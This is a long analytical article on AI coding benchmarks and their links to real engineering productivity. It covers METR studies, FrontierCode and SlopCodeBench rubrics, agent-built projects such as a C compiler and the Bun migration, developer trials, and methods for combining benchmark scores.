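Giving each model only one attempt probably made the models look worse than they would in practice, since a human contributor reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. For this reason METR doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable code, and The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* goes too far in reporting that these patches would "never" get merged. But METR also helped the models by removing leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR's *Research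 Update* (2025), a smaller study reviewed by its own staff, had counted missing tests and documentation as failures.

The models are also old by now. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025. METR found weak signs that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but these signs mostly disappeared when it looked only at models that were state of the art at release.

### How FrontierCode turns a review into a score

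Repeating METR's study for every new model would take a lot of maintainers' time. For FrontierCode, maintainers write down their standards once, so that software can apply them to any number of patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each.

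Every task has a rubric of weighted criteria. Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

Ordinary tests check most of the required behaviour. The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, since a test that passes before the repair would not have caught the bug. Other checks limit which files a patch may change and how many lines it may add, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. If an agent names a function differently from the reference solution, a language model can adapt the tests to match, which should prevent failures like the one in the Pylint task.

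In one task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, the agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings, and use it for every warning in the code. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first through the new function and printed the others directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if a programmer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of these warnings would reach the file, and the maintainer made this a blocker.

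Here is how a rubric for that task might grade two patches. The weights and results are invented.

| Criterion | Blocker | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings appear at every verbosity setting | Yes | 3 | Pass | Pass |
| The project's existing tests still pass | Yes | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| Whole messages go through `LOG_WARNING()` | Yes | 2 | Pass | Fail |
| The agent's new tests fail on the old code | No | 2 | Fail | Pass |
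| The code is easy to read | No | 1 | Pass | Pass |

Each patch earns 8 of the 10 points. Patch A scores 80%, but patch B fails a blocker, so it scores zero. If an agent writes A in two of its five runs and B in the other three, its pass rate is 40% and its average score is 32%. If the maintainer had treated the third criterion as desirable instead of essential, the same five runs would have averaged 80%.

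### FrontierCode 2.0

Version 2.0, from October 2026, asks for larger changes and has 43% more blocking criteria. Cognition, which makes the benchmark, added many criteria for what it calls thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in a neighbouring part of the code, a thorough agent fixes it in both places.

Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. On 132 tasks, the gap between Opus and Astra could easily be due to chance, but the gap between Astra and Grok probably isn't. Scores are also more spread out on version 2.0, where eight models that Cognition lists for both versions spanned 28 points, compared with 11 points on version 1.1.

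Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and ranks its own model, SWE-2, on this leaderboard. The results don't look biased in its favour, since SWE-2 was third of the eight on version 1.1 and fell to sixth on version 2.0. But the tasks are private, so outsiders can't check them. Epoch AI republishes Cognition's scores for version 1.1 without running the test itself, and notes that the models ran in several harnesses, including Devin. Cognition's evidence that its grading is accurate is also vague, because Lu and colleagues describe an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro as a reduction in wrong solutions accepted in one place and as a reduction in all errors in another.

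*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), a separate benchmark with a similar scoring rule, gives some support to the top of the ranking. It tested seven models on 100 change requests by practising engineers, with blockers and partial credit. Opus 5.5 led with 67.3% and Astra followed with 63.7%, again too close to separate, while Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 46.5%. Each benchmark has its own tasks and weights, so the higher scores than on FrontierCode don't mean that these tasks are closer to real work or that FrontierCode is too harsh. Consistency was still a problem, as no model earned full credit in all five runs on 80 of the 100 tasks.

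### Correct, but not "tasteful"

FrontierCode combines correctness and quality in one number. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, the source of the earlier figures on test awareness, reports them separately. A patch counts towards its basic solve rate if it passes the prepared tests and any further tests an agent writes to suit the patch. To count as "tasteful", the patch must also pass four quality checks, which cover a task-specific rubric, unnecessary code, the project's usual practices and a comparison with an expert's solution.

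| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Tasteful as a share of basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 36.8% | 27.4% | 74% |

Gemini 4 Argon solves almost 20 points more of the tasks than GPT-5.6 Terra, yet the two are practically tied on tasteful solutions. A team that wants a quick prototype and a team that will maintain the code for years could reasonably choose different models from this table. (Terra's 74% may flatter it slightly. A model that solves fewer tasks probably solves the easier ones, which leave less room for bad design.)

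Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge the code's style and approach, and code passes if its average score is above 2 out of 5. Snorkel AI, a data company, says it calibrated this threshold against human reviewers but doesn't report how often the judges agreed with them. The judges might favour code that resembles their own, though it is mildly reassuring that only 41% of GPT-5.4's correct solutions passed as tasteful.

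### Code the agent has to build on later

A reviewer can only guess whether a change will cause trouble later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this by having an agent repeatedly extend its own code. ("Slop" is slang for poor work that AI produces in bulk.) The benchmark has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in all.

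In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. At the second checkpoint, it has to add support for JavaScript and C++. Later checkpoints add searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote Python's rules into every part of the tool at the start has a lot to rewrite at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. The agent never learns later requests in advance, never sees the tests, and starts each checkpoint with only the new instructions and the code it wrote before.

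There are three solve rates. A checkpoint counts as solved *in sequence* if the program passes all the tests for that checkpoint and every earlier one. It counts as solved *in isolation* if the program passes the tests for the new checkpoint, whether or not the older features still work. The *core* rate is the most lenient and covers only behaviour that the instructions state or show directly.

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* listed these results in November 2026, along with two measures of code quality, each scored from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The human averages are from Orlanski and colleagues.

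| Model and reasoning setting | In sequence | In isolation | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
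| 473 human projects | | | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Astra leads GPT-5.5 in sequence by three checkpoints out of 196, very little progress compared with the rise in ProgramBench scores over the same months. None of the 15 models in the original study completed a whole problem.

The low rates in sequence don't by themselves show that the code becomes harder to extend. Suppose an agent has a 32% chance of solving any checkpoint, however messy its code, and a problem has five checkpoints. If the chances are independent and no mistake is ever repaired, it solves the first with probability 0.32, the first two with probability 0.32², and so on. The average is

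(0.32 + 0.32² + 0.32³ + 0.32⁴ + 0.32⁵) / 5 ≈ 9%

The real rates are somewhat higher, probably because successes cluster in the easier problems.

### Erosion and verbosity

The two quality measures look at the code directly. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overloaded functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly the number of decisions in a function plus one. Each function then gets a "mass":

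mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass that belongs to functions with a CC above 10.

In a hypothetical program, the main function has 100 lines and a CC of 20, so its mass is 20 × √100 = 200. Ten small functions have a mass of 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 0.50. A new feature needs five more decisions and 21 more lines. If the agent puts them all in the main function, its mass rises to 25 × √121 = 275 and erosion rises to 0.58. If the agent writes a separate function instead, erosion falls to about 0.47.

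Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of a list of wasteful patterns, such as a hand-written loop that does the job of a built-in function.

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines, partly because the model wrote out the same pair of branches for each of seven options. Erosion also rose in human projects, but less often, in 53% of the 473 histories the researchers sampled.

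At least one model no longer looks more verbose than people. Astra's verbosity score of 0.16 is below the human average, though its erosion score is still well above the human average. Judging by the two rows for Opus 5.5, more reasoning seems to reduce both verbosity and erosion, but it didn't help that model solve more checkpoints, and it cost about four times as much.

The comparison with people is rough. Many of the human projects are mature frameworks, while the agents were writing small tools from scratch. A checkpoint adds a whole feature, but a human commit (a saved change) may only correct a typo. The list of wasteful patterns also came partly from habits the researchers had seen in agents' code, so it could easily miss people's bad habits.

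### Does messy code make the next change harder?

*SlopCodeBench* shows that agents' code gets messier and that they do worse as a problem goes on. The share of checkpoints on which they passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end. The later checkpoints may be harder, so this drop doesn't establish that the messier code caused the failures.

Messy code may not be the main obstacle to solving checkpoints. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. If messy code had been the main obstacle, the model should have solved more checkpoints, but its rate in sequence fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. With the same instructions, GPT-5.4 also did slightly worse, and GPT-5.3 Codex did the same as before.

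The extra instructions may have distracted the models from the task, and eight checkpoints may be too few for good structure to help. Still, *Reading the SlopCodeBench Paper* (2026) seems right to question what the benchmark's findings measure, though it accepts the findings themselves. Researchers could test whether tidy code helps with later work by giving the same agent the same next checkpoint with two equally correct versions of a program, one tidy and one messy.

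### Are the rubrics only taste?

A sceptic could say that all of this measures how closely a model matches particular people's preferences. The best evidence for that view is that the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged, so human work would not reliably pass the standard that the models failed.

However, the maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and the human patches averaged about 90%. Around 85% of them scored at least 80%, which suggests that much of the disagreement over human code concerned finishing touches. If the same were true of the AI patches, a more lenient standard should have closed most of the gap. When METR counted every patch rated over 80% as acceptable, adjusted scores were still only about half of what the tests implied. Taste therefore explains some rejections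 but probably not most of the difference between the models and the human programmers.

It is unclear how often two maintainers would agree about the same patch. METR had two reviewers for scikit-learn but divided the patches between them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that rubric design is subjective. As one safeguard against rigid rubrics, each task's author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference one and checks that it passes. But the same person wrote the rubric, and another maintainer of the project might have chosen different blockers.

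It is also doubtful whether human code would pass FrontierCode. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because reviews kept finding edge cases that the original had missed. In one case, an AI auditor found a security hole in the merged code. Applying a higher standard than real projects do is useful for finding weaknesses in models, but it means that Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% doesn't show that maintainers would reject more than half of its work. Cognition could settle this by grading the original merged changes with its own rubrics. If those changes averaged 60%, for instance, Opus 5.5's score would be about three-quarters of the human score.

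Even a rubric based purely on taste can be useful to someone who shares that taste, because a contributor to jsonschema has to satisfy its maintainers. A company with different coding habits needs to know how much of a low score comes from broken behaviour and how much from choices like the one about `LOG_WARNING()`. It could find out if FrontierCode published a separate score for behavioural blockers, much as Senior SWE-Bench does with its basic rate.

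## Do scores predict results in real engineering work?

A company that picks the higher-scoring model hopes it will produce more or better software. A few very large projects, in which agents wrote nearly all the code, suggest that it might.

### Large projects built mostly by agents

One is a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one from scratch in two weeks. Its author, Carlini, works for Anthropic, which published the account in February 2026. The agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. Their compiler can build the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

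Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and feedback that guided the agents. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks on each change. The agents also got stuck compiling the Linux kernel, because all 16 hit the same bug and then overwrote one another's fixes. To solve this, Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, so if the kernel failed, the problem was in the files the new compiler had handled. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

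The compiler can't replace GCC. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 computers, because its own code for that stage came to over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. The programs it compiles are less efficient than those GCC produces with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but the fixes often broke something else. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who has worked on several well-known compilers, was generally impressed.

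Opus 4.6 also completed none of the programs in ProgramBench. This conflicts with the compiler result less than it seems to, because the compiler cost about 1,750 times as much as the model's average ProgramBench attempt, and a 99% pass rate would have counted as a failure on ProgramBench.

Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 produced one that could. Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by then, so its scores did little to predict the improvement.

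Cursor's project, from January 2026, was larger. The company's post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes hundreds of agents working at once and writing over a million lines of code. Willison (2026), in a commentary of the same title, explains that planner agents divided up the work, other agents carried it out, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether the project was finished. The best-known result was a web browser. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that the agents ran for a week without human help, and that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the browser "kind of works".

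That description leaves out most of what a buyer would want to know, such as which web pages the browser displays correctly and how quickly. Cursor's cost figure, "trillions" of tokens, is also vague. At the compiler's average of about $9 per million tokens, one trillion tokens would cost about $9 million. The real bill was probably much lower, because AI companies charge less for text that a model has already processed.

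The third case is a report from the payments company Stripe, included in Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5. Stripe reported that the model completed a migration (one kind of change made throughout a codebase) across 50 million lines of Ruby in a day, and that the work would have taken a whole team over two months by hand. The announcement omits what the migration changed, how many lines it touched, what it cost, how engineers prepared for it and what went wrong.

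The 50 million lines are weaker evidence of the model's ability than they seem. Stripe's *Formatting an entire 25 million line codebase overnight* describes how an ordinary formatting tool made a simple change to half as much code in one night. Stripe also has about 1.2 million automated tests for this codebase, which probably gave the model unusually thorough feedback.

The migration of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the Zig language to Rust is better documented. Anthropic reports that agents wrote a million lines in under two weeks for about $165,000. The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests before it replaced the old one, but 19 faults appeared afterwards, all since fixed. In one benchmark, memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609. About 4% of the new code is in "unsafe" blocks, which are exempt from some of Rust's safety checks.

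Jarred Sumner, Bun's co-founder, who now works at Anthropic, wrote a rulebook for the translation with Claude's help and tried it on three files before applying it to all 1,448. The trial exposed two problems that would otherwise have spread throughout the project.

Reports of fast migrations can leave out this kind of preparation. The software company Asana had over 4,000 test files to move off an old testing tool. It began the migration in 2024, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI*, and much of the early work went into preparing the codebase.

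Anthropic says migrations suit agents because the old code serves as a complete specification, existing tests show whether the new code works, and different agents can work on thousands of files at once. Carlini's agents had similar help from GCC and the compiler test suites. These projects are therefore good evidence that agents can produce a great deal of working code when they can check it automatically. They don't show how often such projects succeed, because every account came from a company that sells AI models or tools, or from one of its early customers, and companies rarely publicize the attempts they abandon.

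### When experienced developers used AI

Trials with working developers avoid that problem because the researchers decide in advance which tasks to count. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers had worked for an average of five years on their projects, which were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

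The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. Most developers used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers described each task before the random assignment, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting one job into several small ones.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

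These figures are now out of date. They describe early-2025 tools used by people who knew their code extremely well, and the paper warns that later models might speed up the same developers. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is still relevant because much of the newer evidence consists of people's own estimates.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first, and over 800 tasks. In the table below, a minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

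| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the study was missing the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

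One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks could hide a large time saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer holds back the tenth task, the trial's results will show no saving.

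The first trial had some of this problem too. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* describes holding back important or daunting tasks, and large new projects on which AI might have helped more. An outside reanalysis of the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. Even with assumptions that deliberately favored AI, it estimated a speed-up of only about 20%.

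People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They also recalled that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI. The survey and the trial covered different people, so both results could be right. But METR staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the survey.

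### What the AI companies report

Companies that build frontier models have more recent evidence than any published trial provides. In an October 2026 securities filing, described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. It also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

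Google DeepMind sounded more cautious the same month. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. The two companies' shares are compatible because they measure different things. If an engineer asks for a change, corrects the agent once and approves the result, the change counts toward the 88% even if the model wrote every line.

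Neither share measures how much useful work got done, and the number of lines doesn't either. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts Bun's original code at 535,496 lines, so the agents in the migration wrote nearly twice as many lines for a program meant to do the same things. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of expected work when they could use AI, even though they took longer to finish. Counting completed changes has a similar weakness because AI can make it easier to split one change into three.

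Epoch AI tried to measure real engineering work by asking three language models how long an engineer without AI would need for each change to OpenAI's Codex harness. It then added up the estimates for each of 41 core contributors by day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days included more than 24 hours of estimated work, up from about 1% in late 2025.

That is a large rise in a few months, but Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time AI saved, because without AI the engineers would have left some of the code unwritten or chosen a simpler design. The judges' estimates were also imprecise. On a typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest.

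The effect on a person's total output is even smaller, because AI helps with only part of the work. METR (2026) discusses an estimate in which Claude cuts the time for certain tasks by 80%. Those tasks have a weight of only about 11% in all work, so under a standard economic model total output rises by around 17%. METR thinks even this is probably too high, because people tend to give Claude the tasks on which it saves the most time.

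### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

An AI company's most important engineering product is its next model, so faster progress on models would be better evidence than more code. METR looked for faster progress in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with access to internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks. Much of what METR found is public only in outline because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers.

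METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on an index combining many benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

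Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the second is true, scores don't reflect each company's progress equally well.

This result matters for forecasting AI progress, but it can't show that scores predict real engineering results, because the public evidence consists of scores. METR is uncertain how progress on well-specified tasks relates to broader work. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another METR analysis, adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

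A twofold acceleration may sound modest beside a 45-fold rise in code. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a very large speed-up in people's work could shrink to a factor of two. Model progress depends on better methods and on more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding methods, in turn, takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

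rate of finding methods ∝ √(labor × computing power)

With computing power unchanged, labor would have to increase by a factor of about four to nine, the square of two to three. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest improvements are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which fits that estimate well. But the calculation depends on several rough assumptions, and the staff reports may be unreliable, since developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time.

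The evidence from Google DeepMind has become harder to interpret. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in an interview published on 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. That may reflect a real change since October, but a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than the October report, which drew on the company's own index of model capability and showed it rising at a steady rate.

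### Why might scores and practice differ?

Slow adoption, a common explanation for AI's small effects at work, doesn't fit this evidence well, though it may be right for many companies. In the 2025 trial, developers used AI on more than four-fifths of the recorded tasks that allowed it, and some people refused to join the second trial because they had adopted AI so thoroughly.

Review time is a better candidate. A benchmark ends when the tests run, but a developer has to read the code, decide whether to trust it and sometimes start again. Suppose a task takes four hours by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 15 minutes on instructions and then reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent has failed. The average times would be:

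| Agent's success rate | 30-minute review | 2-hour review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 45 min | 4 h 15 min |
| 80% | 1 h 33 min | 3 h 3 min |
| 95% | 57 min | 2 h 27 min |

An agent that fails half the time is still worth using if its work is quick to review, but it wastes the developer's time if review is slow. When review is slow and the agent succeeds 95% of the time, the developer spends most of the remaining time on review. This assumes that review catches every failure. METR (2026) points out that some hard-to-check tasks are worth delegating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. It gives this as a reason not to treat its "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, as the length of task a company can delegate.

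Review probably explains only part of the 2025 slowdown, though. When AI was allowed, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. Even with that time removed, their tasks would have taken about 4% longer than without AI (1.19 × 0.87 ≈ 1.04). The rest of the lost time must have gone to other things, such as writing instructions or sitting idle.

Vague goals and unwritten knowledge seem at least as important. The developers in the trial said that AI missed things about their projects that they knew from experience, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Similarly, agents in LoLBench did much better once they received details that the proposals had left out.

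Benchmarks tend to omit vague goals and review because designers choose tasks that software can grade. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that automatic scoring makes its tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgments. To get a clear pass or fail, a designer has to set the goal in advance, and nobody has to review code that tests can grade. This choice of tasks therefore seems to be the most basic of the four explanations. It is also consistent with the success of the compiler and the Bun migration, which had clear goals and automatic checks like a benchmark's.

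If that is right, scores should predict results best for companies whose work comes with thorough tests, and worst where engineers spend most of their time working out what to build. None of the studies here tests this directly, because the trials compared AI with no AI, not a high-scoring model with a lower-scoring one. A new trial could randomly give developers a higher-scoring or lower-scoring model for each task and measure whether they finish more work with the higher-scoring one. More developers would probably agree to take part, since nobody would have to work without AI.

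## Can many benchmarks be combined into one measure of capability?

No single benchmark covers everything engineers do, so evaluators often combine scores from many benchmarks into one number. They can average the scores, use them to estimate ability on a common scale, or express the results as the time a person would need for the same tasks.

### Averaging the scores

Artificial Analysis takes an average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. If sᵢ is a model's score on test i and wᵢ is that test's weight, then

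index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉

Knowledge work, coding, science and a "general" category each count for 25%. Within coding, FrontierCode 2.0 counts for 15% and Terminal-Bench 4.0 for 10%.

Raschka lists the category scores of Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. Their average is 26.05, close to the published total of 26.0. A hypothetical rival scoring 30, 30, 15 and 25 in the same categories would average 25.0, behind Mistral Large 4. If coding counted for 40% and the other categories for 20% each, the rival would lead by 26.0 to 24.6.

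A test's influence on the index depends on its weight, how much models' scores differ, and how its results are converted to percentages. If the leading models all scored about the same on FrontierCode, its 15% weight would barely affect their order. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, gives each model a chess-style rating, and Artificial Analysis converts it to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A 200-point lead in the rating therefore adds 1.5 points to the index, and would add 3 if the divisor were 1,000.

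Changing the tests in a combined measure can suddenly change its results. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) keeps a copy of the scores from 7 June 2026. Nine days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published new scores under version 4.1.

| Model | 7 June | 16 June (version 4.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 |

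MiniMax M3's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro disappeared, and Opus 4.8's lead over MiniMax M3 grew from about 7 points to 12, though the models had presumably not changed. New graders can also change scores, which rose slightly when Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models in August.

The main benefit of averaging is less noise. If the errors on the tests are independent, then

(standard error of index)² = w₁²(SE₁)² + … + w₉²(SE₉)²

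With the current weights, and a standard error of 4 points on every test, the index has an error of only about 1.4 points.

To use a combined score, the reader has to accept that its weights suit their purpose and that a point on one test is worth as much as a point on another. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for particular professions, weighted by how often each capability appears in that field's work. In the finance and accounting index, for example, multi-step office tasks count for 30% and business knowledge for 25%. This is a better basis for weights than counting four parts equally, provided each test represents the capability it stands for.

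Averaging also requires every model to take every test. When leading models saturate a test and the evaluator replaces it, the old and new average scores are no longer comparable.

### Fitting a scale of ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids that problem with item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI likens the result to chess ratings, where players and puzzles can both have a number. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

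expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from a table of scores with many gaps. It compares the difficulty of two benchmarks using models that have scores on both. It can then place a model with a score on only the first benchmark on the same scale as a model with a score on only the second.

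Take WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, an older relative of ARC-AGI-3. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. Suppose model P scored 60% on WeirdML and never took ARC-AGI, while model Q scored 70% on ARC-AGI and never took WeirdML. Rearranging the formula gives

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

P: 145.4 + 0.405 / 0.08 ≈ 150.5

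Q: 145.4 + 0.847 / 0.21 ≈ 149.4

P ranks slightly higher despite its lower percentage, because scores on WeirdML rise more slowly with ability. The formula also predicts that P would score about 74% on ARC-AGI and Q about 58% on WeirdML. A one-point gap based on one test per model would mean very little, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. It also publishes a 90% interval for each model's ability.

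The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

Such a scale lets researchers compare models over periods in which individual benchmarks saturate. For example, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents the method and also uses it to look for sudden accelerations in progress. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration used Anthropic's own combined index, the AECI, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

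To show that progress is accelerating, a scale must measure the size of gains as well as rank the models. A gain of five ECI points near the bottom of the scale represents the same improvement as a gain of five near the top only if the logistic curve has the right shape. A different curve might keep the models in the same order but make steady progress look like acceleration, or acceleration look like steady progress.

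The larger assumption is that all the scores mainly reflect one ability. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and near chance on GPQA's graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single value of C can describe both. An uneven model's C will also depend on which tests it took. If a developer published only the coding scores of a model that was weak at science, the model's C would probably be too high.

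A high position on the scale doesn't show that a model can do a particular job, either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two in the title, which have the highest ECI scores.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled professionals on the tasks, has each model attempt them several times, and fits this curve:

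p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β is the slope. The curve has the same shape as Epoch AI's, but it uses the logarithm of human time instead of a fitted difficulty. Because of the logarithm, doubling the human time reduces the odds of success by the same factor whether the task goes from one hour to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

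For a model with a horizon of 12 hours and an illustrative slope of 0.6, the predictions are:

| Time a person needs | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

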